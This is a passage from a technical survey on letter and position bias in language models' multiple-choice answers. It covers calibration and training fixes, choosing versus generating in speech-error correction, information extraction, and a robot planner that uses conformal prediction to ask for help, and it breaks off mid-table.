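*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses real, unlabeled inputs instead of artificial ones. It averages each label's log-probability over a batch of these inputs (about ten were enough) and subtracts that average from the label's log-probability on each input.

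All these methods end with the same step, score = log p(label) − log prior(label). They differ in where the prior comes from:

| Method | Source of the prior | Data needed | Extra runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PriDe | Each letter's average log-probability over the rotations | Unlabeled sample, 5 percent of the questions | 0.15 per question with four options |
| Contextual calibration | Label probabilities when "N/A" replaces the input | None | 1 to 3 per prompt |
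| Domain-context calibration | Average label probabilities over random words | Unlabeled texts from the task | About 20 per prompt |
| Batch calibration | Each label's average log-probability over real inputs | About 10 unlabeled inputs | None |

Inputs meant to be empty can still bias the model. In QNLI, one of the tasks Zhou and colleagues tested, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Replacing both with "N/A" makes them identical, which biases the model toward predicting that they belong together. Contextual calibration divides by the resulting incorrect prior, which cut the accuracy of the smallest PaLM 2 model they tested from 81.2 to 56.9 percent. Accuracy was 65.6 percent with random words instead of "N/A" and 82.5 percent with batch calibration. Over 13 tasks, the same model averaged 66.2 percent uncorrected, 62.4 with contextual calibration, 65.0 with random words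 and 74.4 with batch calibration. All three methods raised the largest model's average accuracy, and batch calibration raised it most, from 75.2 to 81.1 percent.

*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) tested the older methods more widely, on ten models and 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Contextual calibration brought little or no gain in accuracy and made the bias considerably worse in instruction-tuned models. Calibrating with random words helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models when it had eight or more. Reif and Schwartz propose estimating the prior from the prompt's own labeled examples, by leaving each one out in turn and having the model predict its label. This gave the best accuracy of the calibration methods they compared, and the lowest bias when the prompt had 8 or 16 examples.

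Batch calibration can introduce errors because its average mixes the model's preference with the true frequency of the labels. Suppose 80 percent of the reviews in a batch are positive and the model is unbiased and accurate. Its average probability for "Positive" will be around .80, and dividing each label's probability by its average turns a review with .70 for "Positive" into a negative one. PriDe would not make this error with option letters, because its rotations put every text at every letter equally often. An unbiased model therefore gets an even prior regardless of the answer key. When labeled examples are available, Zhou and colleagues partly correct the problem by multiplying the prior by an adjustable strength before subtracting it. They set the strength with a search over 128 examples, which raised the average over the 13 tasks from 74.3 to 75.3 percent.

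### What each correction changes

In October 2026, Ok and colleagues compared corrections on the same questions, using their 41 models and the benchmarks with at least three options. Besides PriDe, they tested a variant of batch calibration, which uses each letter's average probability on a sample of questions, and the reversal product, a form of averaging that Wei and colleagues had proposed and that takes little compute. The reversal product runs each question twice, once with the options in the given order and once in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each option's text, and picks the text with the largest product.

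In the table below, a ranking reversal is a pair of models that swap places when the options rotate. The last column counts questions that a model answers with the same wrong option in every rotation.

| Method | Accuracy range (points) | Ranking reversals (% of pairs) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in questions stuck on one wrong answer (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.7 | 15.4 | | |
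| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration, variant | 8.2 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch variant, then reversal product | 4.6 | 10.5 | +2.9 | +6.8 |

PriDe and the reversal product affect different parts of the bias, though they look about equally good by accuracy range alone. On average, PriDe lowered the skew, which is how strongly the changing answers favor certain letters, by about a third and did not change the flip rate. The reversal product reduced the number of flipping questions by about a third and the skew by about a quarter.

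After PriDe, nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped, because it corrects each ordering separately and does not make the answers agree across rotations. Ranking reversals stayed at 15.4 percent because two models can swap places only if the questions they answer correctly change with the order, and those changes come from questions that flip.

The estimated prior measures a real letter preference. When Ok and colleagues divided by the same prior with its letters scrambled, the skew increased. They also added artificial letter preferences of four shapes to models' stored logits. PriDe largely removed each one after re-estimating its prior.

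The reversal product cancels some letter preferences exactly but does not reduce others. Reversing four options moves the text at A to D and the text at B to C. Multiplying probabilities adds logits, so the outer texts receive the bonuses of A and D, and the inner texts receive those of B and C. If the bonuses from A to D are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, both sums are zero and the preference disappears. If they are +0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and +0.3, the outer texts gain 0.6 and the inner texts lose 0.6. The logits due to content also count twice, so the preference is as large relative to the content as it was before. In real models, about half of the preference was of this second kind. A prior correction removes much of it, which is why combining the two methods narrows the range further.

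The last column shows a risk of aiming for consistency. The reversal product raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions on which the model consistently chose the same wrong answer by 6.2 points. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model settled on the option it had already chosen most often across the orderings. Combining two orderings strengthens the model's existing tendency toward an answer, even when that answer is wrong.

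### Preferences that vary between questions

PriDe uses one average prior for every question, but a question's own prior may differ. Suppose the planet question's prior is .45, .30 and .25, while the average over the sample is .60, .25 and .15. Before the correction, the model answers A in all three rotations, naming a different planet each time. After division by the average prior, it chooses C, B and C, which correspond to Mercury, Mercury and Mars. The answer still flips, and the model now leans toward C because the correction was too strong for this question. Ok and colleagues think such question-specific preferences may cause some of the remaining flips, along with estimation error, but their experiments do not separate the causes.

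The option texts can also pull a model toward an answer, and a letter prior doesn't capture that. *BUZZY* (Roh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answer probabilities on questions about images with and without the image. The probabilities stayed closer to the text-only ones when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. When it was wrong, the model had often picked an option that seemed plausible from the text alone.

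Their method, BUZZY, runs each question a second time without the image and subtracts half of the text-only logits from the full ones. This also removes a letter preference, to the extent that the preference is present without the image, but BUZZY estimates the correction separately for each question. Across five models and five benchmarks, it raised average accuracy by about 3 to 4 points over the uncorrected models. On the same models, a method from Atabuzzaman and colleagues that corrects only letter and position preferences changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.4 points.

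Subtracting the text-only answer can introduce errors because the text alone is sometimes a good guide, and BUZZY overturned some right answers. Kumar's partial subtraction for answer texts involves the same trade-off. BUZZY also needs a separate source of evidence that a program can remove, and an ordinary exam question has no image to remove.

### When the model hides its probabilities or reasons first

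All the corrections so far need the probability of each letter, which many commercial services don't provide. One workaround is to sample many answers and count them. To apply PriDe to gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues drew 100 replies for each prompt and used the share of each letter as its probability. With only 100 replies, a letter whose true probability is below 1 percent will often not appear at all.

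Calibration helps less with models that reason before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time the model writes its letter. If the final probabilities of A, B and C are .98, .01 and .01, dividing them by priors of .60, .25 and .15 still leaves A far ahead. The correction can't remove any bias that acted during the reasoning.

A majority vote works in both cases. *PageRecall*'s system uses Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, and had chosen D for 22 of 50 test questions. To fix this, *PageRecall* asks each question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in one rotation, and takes the answer text with the most votes. If all three answers differ, it keeps the one from the original order. The vote changed four answers on the test questions, all from wrong to right, which raised accuracy from 84 to 92 percent. It also changed two answers on 41 earlier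 questions, both for the better. If a change were as likely to harm as to help, all six would be improvements by chance about once in 64 times. This evidence is encouraging but thin, and the system still chose D for 20 of the 50 test questions.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, avoid the repeated questions. They put a dash before every option, so there are no letters to prefer, and have the model write out the full text of its answer. A small embedding model, which represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, then finds the option closest to the reply. The language model may reason before answering, and the procedure adds about 3 percent to the computing time.

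NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions and answers made of random words, tests what the letters contribute. The correct option is picked at random, so a model can score above 25 percent only by exploiting the format. With lettered options and five worked examples, all 13 models averaged at least 40 percent, and some passed 95 percent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the examples all had the same answer. When dashes replaced the letters and models had to answer with the full text of an option, their median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points. Several came close to 25 percent, though some stayed near 50.

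The test was harsher than ordinary use because Nowak and colleagues moved the right answers to the same position in both the worked examples and the questions, so a model could score well by copying the letter from the examples. If the examples had mixed answers, copying would not help. On real benchmarks, the dashes cut the variance of accuracy across answer positions to about a third, with a small loss of accuracy. On ARC, the variance fell for 11 of the 13 models.

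The dashes don't remove position preferences, because one option still comes first. They can also lower accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and scored the option texts, their 20 models averaged 2.1 points lower on MMLU without worked examples, but 1.2 points higher with five. Matching by meaning could also fail when options differ only in a number or a "not".

### Training against the preference

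A developer who can train the model may prefer to remove the letter preference during training and avoid correcting it later. The simplest way is to shuffle the options in the training questions. Hu and colleagues tried this with ClozeGER. On business news, the word error rate fell from 3.8 to 3.5 percent, while training on ranked options and calibrating afterward gave 3.3 percent. Calibration gave a lower error rate than shuffling on all nine test sets, usually by half a point or less. They suggest that the habit of choosing A was useful during training because it gave the model a safe answer, the top-ranked transcript, when it was unsure.

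Shuffled training treats each ordering as a separate question. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind PriDe, instead train on all the orderings of a question together. They build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to one prompt, a rule scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely.

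GRPO can fail to reduce option bias at all. Suppose a model always answers A. All its answers score +1 when the correct text is at A and −1 in the other orderings. Within each group, every answer's score equals the average, so the model learns nothing.

The permutation-aware version pools the answers from five orderings, the four rotations of A to D plus the reversal. If the model writes four answers per ordering and gets all four right in one ordering and none in the others, the pooled average score is −0.6. The four right answers score 1.6 above that average and the sixteen wrong ones 0.4 below it, so the model gets a signal to follow the answer's text instead of its letter.

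A second reward is for consistency. An answer earns +1 if its text is the single most common choice across all the orderings and −1 otherwise. Combined with +1 or −1 for correctness, this gives:

| | Most common choice | Any other choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −2 |

When the model's most common choice is wrong, it gets the same reward as a rare right answer, so the consistency reward cancels the incentive to switch. Doubling the weight of the consistency reward would give the wrong choice the higher reward, and doing so brought no overall improvement in the experiments.

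The paper's main comparison mixes two effects, because its untrained models answer directly while the trained ones reason step by step. A separate test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct keeps them apart. The first number in each cell is the accuracy, and the second is the consistency, the average share of the 24 orderings in which the model gives its most common answer:

| Benchmark | Untrained, direct | Untrained, step by step | Trained, direct | Trained, step by step |
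| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyMMLU (short version of MMLU) | 54.2 / 68.9 | 62.4 / 74.3 | 66.5 / 77.9 | 67.9 / 81.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 73.0 / 82.5 | 84.6 / 84.2 | 86.5 / 89.9 | 89.3 / 92.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.3 / 40.0 | 24.5 / 53.9 | 31.0 / 54.1 | 32.1 / 57.2 |

Training improved TinyMMLU scores by 12.3 points with direct answers and 5.5 points with reasoning. Much of that gain comes from reinforcement learning in general, since ordinary GRPO reached 67.3 percent accuracy, almost the same as the new version. Its consistency was lower, at 77.9 against the new version's 81.9. PriDe, applied to the untrained model, reached 59.7 percent accuracy and a consistency of 69.5, which fits Ok and colleagues' finding that it does not remove the flips.

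Training on all 24 orderings instead of five raised the share of TinyMMLU questions that the model's most common answer got right from 75 to 77 percent, but took nearly five times as much computation. The trained model also remained sensitive to layouts that were not in its training data. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy dropped from 89.3 to about 81 percent when Zheng, Yuan and colleagues changed only the letters or only the order of the lines, so that the labels no longer ran from A to D.

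## Choosing against generating in speech correction, information extraction and robot planning

Logit calibration raises the share of blanks that ClozeGER fills correctly, but a speech system needs a correct transcript, which a model can also produce by writing it out. In 2024, Hu and colleagues compared choosing words to fill blanks with free generation on nine sets of recordings, using language models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

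### ClozeGER stage by stage

Both approaches use SpeechGPT, trained further on a total of about 318,000 recognized utterances. The training used LoRA, which trains a small add-on (here 0.12 percent of the model's parameters) and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the free-generation version, the prompt contains the recording and the recognizer's five transcripts, and the model writes a corrected sentence. The last column shows results with ClozeGER's rewriting step added. All numbers are word error rates in percent.

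| Test set | Recognizer alone | Free generation | Cloze test | Cloze test, calibrated | Calibrated, then rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business news (WSJ) | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Accented speech (CommonVoice) | 14.4 | 10.1 | 13.7 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| Lectures (TED-LIUM3) | 6.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Telephone calls (SwitchBoard) | 16.4 | 14.3 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
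| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Background noise (CHiME-4) | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Television (LRS2) | 12.3 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| Flight queries (ATIS) | 7.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Interviews (CORAAL) | 29.2 | 27.6 | 29.1 | 28.1 | 26.7 |

Without calibration, the cloze test did worse than free generation on all nine test sets. With calibration, it did better on four of them (lectures, audiobooks, background noise and television), by 0.1 to 0.3 points, but was still worse on the other five, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. The full pipeline, which includes the rewriting step, beat free generation on all nine.

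The largest gap is on the flight queries, where the calibrated model had an error rate of 6.5 percent and free generation had 2.4 percent. Errors in the context, which no option can correct, explain only part of this. The best whole transcript in each list would give an error rate of 4.1 percent, and the calibrated model could have reproduced that transcript by picking the matching option for every blank, so it must have made many poor choices. Free generation did better than any choice among whole transcripts could. Flight queries have a narrow vocabulary and a few recurring sentence patterns, which a model that writes whole sentences can probably learn from its training examples.

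### The habit of answering A

ClozeGER learned to favor option A, which comes from the recognizer's top-ranked transcript. On business news, it chose A for over 80 percent of the test blanks. The next table compares the percentage of training questions where A is right with the percentage of test blanks the model filled correctly.

| Test set | A is right (training) | Correct blanks, uncalibrated | Correct blanks, calibrated |
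| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business news | 75.5 | 84.7 | 92.6 |
| Lectures | 75.2 | 76.0 | 91.3 |
| Telephone calls | 77.9 | 78.7 | 86.8 |
| Background noise | 77.6 | 74.4 | 87.5 |
| Flight queries | 78.4 | 78.9 | 84.5 |

If A is right as often in the test as in training, always answering A would have done about as well as the uncalibrated model on every set except business news. The model did sometimes choose other answers, since its transcripts had fewer errors than the recognizer's, but those choices were wrong about as often as they were right.

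Hu and colleagues estimated the prior for calibration from only 100 training examples per source, and using more brought little further improvement on most test sets.

After the rewriting step, calibration still had an advantage over shuffling the options during training. On business news, the shuffled version had a final error rate of 2.7 percent and the calibrated version 2.4 percent. Across the nine test sets, the final advantage ranged from zero on audiobooks to 0.7 percentage points on accented speech.

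### Separating the cloze test from the rewriting step

The rewriting step is free generation, so it might account for the whole advantage. To check, Hu and colleagues added the same step to the free-generation version. This lowered its error rate on business news from 2.7 to 2.6 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the cloze pipeline. The cloze pipeline also had the lower error rate on the other eight sets, by 0.1 points (audiobooks) to 1.4 points (television).

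Any one of these differences is weak evidence. The business-news test has 836 sentences of about 17 words each, so a difference of 0.2 points is fewer than 30 words. The agreement across test sets is more convincing, because if the two pipelines were equally good, the same one would win all nine comparisons by chance about once in 256 times.

The cloze format seems to matter more here than calibration. Even without calibration, the cloze test with shuffled options, followed by rewriting, led to fewer errors than writing twice on seven of the nine sets. This may be because the cloze test focuses the model on the words in doubt, and rewriting then starts from a better sentence.

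The audio seems to have contributed little. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaMA-2-7B, which receives only text. The calibrated cloze test beat free generation on five of the nine sets, including television, where the error rates were 9.0 and 10.5 percent. After rewriting, the text-only version was within 0.4 points of the SpeechGPT version on every set and had fewer errors on five. SpeechGPT builds on an older LLaMA model, so the better text model may have made up for the missing audio.

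### GPT-5.1 on West Frisian

A more capable model may gain less from being asked to choose an answer rather than write one. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, tested this on West Frisian, which about 400,000 people speak in the north of the Netherlands. They trained a speech recognizer on 5.5 hours of recordings and gave its five best transcripts to GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. In one version of the task, the model picked the best transcript by number, and in the other it wrote a corrected one.

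| Method | Word error rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Recognizer alone | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.1 chooses one of five transcripts | 12.1 |
| Perfect choice among the five | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.1 writes the transcript | 8.9 |

Choosing among the five transcripts left 3.2 points more errors than writing did. Even perfect choices would have left 0.7 points more, because some correct words are in none of the five. The other 2.5 points come from imperfect choosing. Perfect choices would have cut errors by 3.9 points, and GPT-5.1 cut them by 1.4, the same reduction that Hao and colleagues got by building a simple statistical language model into the recognizer.

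One of their examples shows both parts. The speaker said "der wiene mar sa'n tweintich minsken op de ynformaasjejûn" (there were only about twenty people at the information evening). All five transcripts begin with "de" instead of "der", split the last word in two, and replace "mar" (only) with "mat", "moat" or "hat". When choosing, GPT-5.1 picked the first transcript, which also has "wine" for "wiene" and so contains five errors, although the third has "wiene" and only four. When writing, it produced the sentence without a mistake. A cloze test would not have helped much, because the errors in "der" and the last word would have been in the fixed context, and "mar" would not have been an option.

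A model that knows the language can infer "mar" from the rest of the sentence, but it can't choose the word if no transcript in the list contains it. Choosing a whole transcript also forces the model to accept every error in it. Across the test set, GPT-5.1 left 83.7 percent of the recognizer's sentences unchanged when choosing and improved 13.6 percent, compared with 35.1 percent improved when writing. The high share of unchanged sentences may partly reflect a preference for the first option, which the experiment can't distinguish from a correct judgment that the first transcript is best. Removing such a preference could bring choosing closer to 9.6 percent, but not below it.

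The comparison slightly favors writing, because the figure of 8.9 is the best of five settings with different numbers of worked examples, while choosing had only one setting. When writing at its best setting, GPT-5.1 corrected 1,751 word errors, missed 2,115 and added 422 new ones, or about one new error for every four it fixed.

GPT-5.1 might have seen the test sentences in training, since they come mostly from Wikipedia and other public sources. Hao and colleagues therefore recorded 811 more utterances, using a storybook with no electronic version online and sentences that a native speaker wrote for the study. On these recordings, the recognizer's error rate was 21.1 percent. Always choosing the best of its candidate transcripts would have lowered the rate to 18.0 percent, and the transcripts GPT-5.1 wrote lowered it to 13.8 percent. GPT-5.1 removed about a third of the errors on both the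 original and the new test sets, so memorized text can't explain the result.

Writing didn't help a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in the same way. The model raised the error rate on the public test set from 13.5 percent to 14.7 percent by choosing and to between 13.8 and 14.4 percent by writing. After LoRA training on Frisian, its written transcripts had an error rate of 13.4 percent at best, and it left 97.3 percent of the sentences unchanged.

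### Where writing also falls short

A strong model that rewrites a set of candidate transcripts doesn't always improve on the best one. *Ask, Don't Guess*, from October 2026, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash five transcripts of each utterance recorded by distant microphones, along with ten worked examples. The model's rewrites removed 6 percent of the word errors in meetings and 5 percent at dinner parties. Always picking the best of the five transcripts would have removed 28 and 27 percent, respectively.

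Much of the difference from Frisian comes from the recordings. The recognizer got 30 percent of the words wrong in the meetings and 64 percent at the dinner parties. With so few reliable words, a model has little basis for guessing the others, however well it knows English. The experiment didn't test Gemini choosing from the list, so it's unclear how much of the 28 percent it would have gained that way.

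Rewriting can also damage correct text. When Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, used a plain prompt to ask large models to correct a single transcript, the models sometimes refused, returned nothing, repeated a word many times, continued the story or improved the speaker's grammar. The models often introduced more errors than they removed.

Their remedy has the model choose among candidates as part of generation. GPT-4o first judges whether the sentence contains an error, and if it finds none, the program keeps the sentence. Otherwise the model locates the suspicious word, states its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding candidates and picks one. For "he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers", it lists "breed", "bled" and "brand" and picks "breed". A final check restores the original text if the model has skipped a step. On Mandarin recordings,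 this reduced the character error rate (errors per character instead of per word) from 5.17 to 4.06 percent. On the noisier English audiobooks, the word error rate fell from 9.52 to 8.45 percent. Unlike a cloze test built from several transcripts, this method can correct a word even if the recognizer produced only one version of it.

Peyghan and colleagues describe two other compromises. In one, a model writes freely and a program returns the listed transcript closest to what the model wrote, so the output is always something the recognizer proposed. In the other, a program accepts the top transcript if the system's confidence in it is high, and otherwise lets a model rewrite it using only words from the list.

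Choosing and writing may both fail on technical terms without further training. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words* (Yamashita, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic speech made from Japanese medical case reports. Whisper recognized 27.6 percent of the rare words, and GPT-4o-mini raised this only to 30.5 percent by rewriting from five transcripts.

They then trained GPT-4o-mini on examples built around a list of such words. A language model wrote four sentences for each word, a speech synthesizer read them in seven voices, and Whisper transcribed the results, which gave pairs of faulty and correct text. The trained model got 85.0 percent of the rare words right, and the character error rate fell from 17.6 to 8.6 percent. This method requires a list of the important words in advance, and those words could also be used as options in a cloze question.

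### Selection in information extraction

When a program labels the names, relations or events in a text, the possible labels are known, so a list of choices can include all of them. *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (2023) compared large models that write out the labels with small models trained for the task, on nine datasets. The large models did better only when there were few label types and very few training examples. With hundreds of examples, the small models were clearly ahead. They were also much faster. On 500 sentences from a relation-extraction test, a small RoBERTa model took 1.4 seconds and Codex took 152.

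The study's combined system therefore gives the large model only the cases where the small model has low confidence, and has it choose among the small model's top labels. These are GPT-4's F1 scores on those cases.

| Dataset | Share of cases passed on | F1 of the small model | F1 after GPT-4's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FewNERD (names) | 3.2% | 31.9 | 40.7 |
| TACREV (relations) | 9.1% | 25.3 | 43.0 |
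| ACE05 (events) | 1.6% | 31.1 | 57.9 |

Because so few cases go to GPT-4, the gains over whole datasets are small. Compared with a combination of two small models, F1 rose from 62.6 to 63.6 on the names, from 74.1 to 75.9 on the relations and from 66.5 to 67.8 on the events. When GPT-4 had to choose from all the labels and got no worked examples, the system was no better than the small models alone. A stronger model didn't always help on the difficult cases. InstructGPT lowered F1 on the hard FewNERD cases from 31.4 to 28.3.

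On FewNERD with ten training examples per label, InstructGPT scored 54.6 when it wrote out the names and their types. A small model scored 61.4 alone and 62.7 when InstructGPT chose the answers in hard cases. The small model finds the names and labels most of them itself, so these scores don't cleanly compare the two formats. The method also depends on the small model's confidence calibration, because a case never reaches InstructGPT if the small model is confident about a wrong label.

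Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for recasting relation extraction as multiple choice. Datasets for training models to follow instructions contain many question-answering tasks and hardly any relation extraction, so the recast task is closer to what the models were trained on. The gains were largest for text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and for FLAN-T5 XXL. This reason may apply less to newer models with more varied training data. The advantage of a short list of likely labels doesn't depend on training data in the same way.

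### A robot that asks when several options remain

Choosing has another advantage in planning, because a robot can use the probability of each option to decide when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that does this. Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it. A language model reads a text description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. KnowNo then adds option E, "an option not listed here", and reads the model's probability for each of the five letters.

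The program keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose. If the right answer is E, the person says what to do instead, so the robot can avoid a wrong action even when the right one isn't listed. This differs from ClozeGER and the Frisian experiment, where the model had to pick a listed answer even when none was right.

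Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a written plan depends heavily on its length. When they used the probability of the full text instead, the system performed poorly.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. With a target of 85 percent and 400 example scenarios, the procedure is:

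1. A person marks the right option in each of the 400 scenarios.
2. For each scenario, the program computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high result means that the model considered the right option unlikely.
3. The program sorts the 400 results from low to high and takes the 341st, because 85 percent of 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341.
4. If that result is .93, the threshold is 1 − .93 = .07. In a new scenario, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least .07.

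If the model gives the plastic bowl .52, the metal bowl .35 and each of the other options less than .07, two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its result is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is at least 341/401, or 85.04 percent, and in those cases the right option is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A model that gave every option .20 would still meet the target, but the threshold would also be .20, so the set would include every option and the robot would always ask.

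The 85 percent is an average over all possible sets of 400 examples, and an unlucky set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore choose a stricter threshold, so that they can be 99 percent sure of reaching 85 percent with their particular set. With 400 examples, this means aiming for about 89 percent.

Tasks with several steps need another change, because three independent steps that each succeed 85 percent of the time would all succeed only 61 percent of the time, and the robot's earlier actions also affect what it faces later. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one example and score it by the lowest probability the model gives the right option at any step. If those probabilities were .9, .4 and .7, the task's score would be .4. Every step passes the threshold exactly when the lowest-scoring one does, so the program can apply the same threshold at each step, and the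 guarantee covers the complete task.

### Assumptions and help rates

The guarantee has several conditions:

- New scenarios must resemble the calibration examples, so a new household with other habits may need new ones. Labeling 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for one-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.
- The person must answer correctly when the robot asks.
- The text description must include the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step.
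- The success rate is an average over scenarios. A robot could meet an 85 percent target while failing at half of a rare type of request.

Ren and colleagues tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen with a target success rate of 85 percent. They compared their method with a simpler one that adds options, from most to least probable, until their total probability passes a set level. They adjusted that level so that both methods planned equally well.

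| Method | Right plan | Robot asked for help | Average number of options kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 62% | 0% | |
| Simpler method | 87% | 81% | 2.38 |
| KnowNo | 87% | 67% | 2.22 |
| KnowNo with GPT-3.5 | 87% | 86% | 2.50 |

The first three rows use PaLM-2L, a Google model. KnowNo met its target and asked for help less often than the simpler method, but still in two out of three cases. Ren and colleagues made many of the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The robot completed the task in only 76 percent of trials, since it sometimes had the right plan but failed to carry it out.

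In another test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items for a person whose preferences it only partly knew. The target was a correct plan in 75 percent of trials, and the robot achieved 76 percent over 50 trials. It asked for help at 58 percent of the steps and at least once in 92 percent of the trials. Without help, it planned correctly in 41 percent of trials.

In the test behind the GPT-3.5 row, which did not use the physical robot, the model had an option bias. It favored D and E and avoided A and B, which made its probabilities less informative. The guarantee still held, but the robot asked for help in 86 percent of cases. Logit calibration could lower that rate by making the probabilities reflect the options' content more closely. The developer would have to apply the same correction to the example scenarios before setting the threshold, or the guarantee would no longer hold.

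Prompting the model to list all the options that might be right gave the worst results of the methods Ren and colleagues compared in simulated tasks. Running 20 different prompts and counting the answers worked well at moderate targets, but took 20 times as much computation. In some scenarios none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so no threshold could have included it.

### Asking the speaker to repeat

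The same remedy helps with noisy speech, where the right words may be missing from both the list and the context. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, a small network runs alongside the recognizer and estimates how likely a clearer repetition of each word is to correct an error. When it finds a doubtful passage, the system quotes two words and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. A language model then uses the repetition to correct that passage and can't change anything else.

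The cost measure counts each interruption as 1 and each repeated word as 0.05. At a cost of about 6 per minute, the system removed 23 percent of the word errors in meetings when a synthetic voice gave the replies, and 16 percent when the replies came from a microphone the speaker wore. The system needed a cost of about 2 per minute to do better than Gemini's rewriting, which removed 6 percent without any questions.

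The system has no guarantee like KnowNo's. The replies were also simulated, and each contained the missing words. Real speakers might paraphrase, repeat only part of the passage or add something new, which would make the correction harder.

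## How listed options change what the model does

Developers give a speech corrector or a robot planner a list of candidates to limit the errors the model can make. The model can also use the list as evidence, by inferring what kind of answer the question requires, comparing the options and, in most tests, assuming that one is correct. Some of this is ordinary reasoning, but some of it lets a model score well without the skill the test was designed to measure.

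### Answering without the question

Researchers can measure how much the options reveal about the answer by deleting the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models this way on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. The prompt contained only the lettered options, after worked examples in the same form. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat the score from always choosing the most common letter. LLaMA-2 70B got 58.5 percent on HellaSwag, where random guessing gives 25 percent.

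They then tested possible reasons why models can answer from the options alone. A model that had memorized the answer key should still give the right letter when all four options have the same text, or no text. The models beat the baseline on such prompts only once, and barely, though a model that had memorized an answer's wording but not its letter would also fail this test. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they judged each option alone as true or false than when they saw all four together, so part of their accuracy comes from comparing the options. When LLaMA wrote the missing question first and then answered it, it chose the right option and wrote a question that fit the list in 43 ARC cases. In 42 percent of those, its question meant the same as the original.

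Reasoning models write out their steps, which gives researchers more evidence of how they choose an answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options, without the questions, for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC. The researchers sorted 180 of the written traces by strategy. Some models eliminated options that were false on their own, such as a food chain in which rabbits eat mice. Others noticed that three of the four options were non-renewable resources, or guessed the missing question. A few used cues unrelated to the subject, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When models guessed the question on ARC, their guess matched the original in 83 percent of the cases they answered correctly and 9 percent of those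 they answered incorrectly.

Balepur and colleagues therefore object to treating every such success as a flaw, because science tests are partly meant to check whether someone can rule out false statements. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its answer, but GPT-5 could predict the chosen letter from that reasoning more than 90 percent of the time.

The options in a professional exam can reveal the answer without the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 questions that Ukraine publishes for testing appellate judge candidates. One asks what a person under 14 may do independently. Two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the wording of the Civil Code, so someone who knows the code could pick it without seeing the question. Claude Haiku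 4.5 scored 38.3 percent when given only the options. It answered 1,419 questions correctly in all eight random orderings of the options, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. It did more than recognize quotations, because a program that searched Ukrainian legislation for each option's opening words got only 12.8 percent.

A small model can learn to exploit such clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without the question and tested it on questions it had not seen:

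| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only, after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
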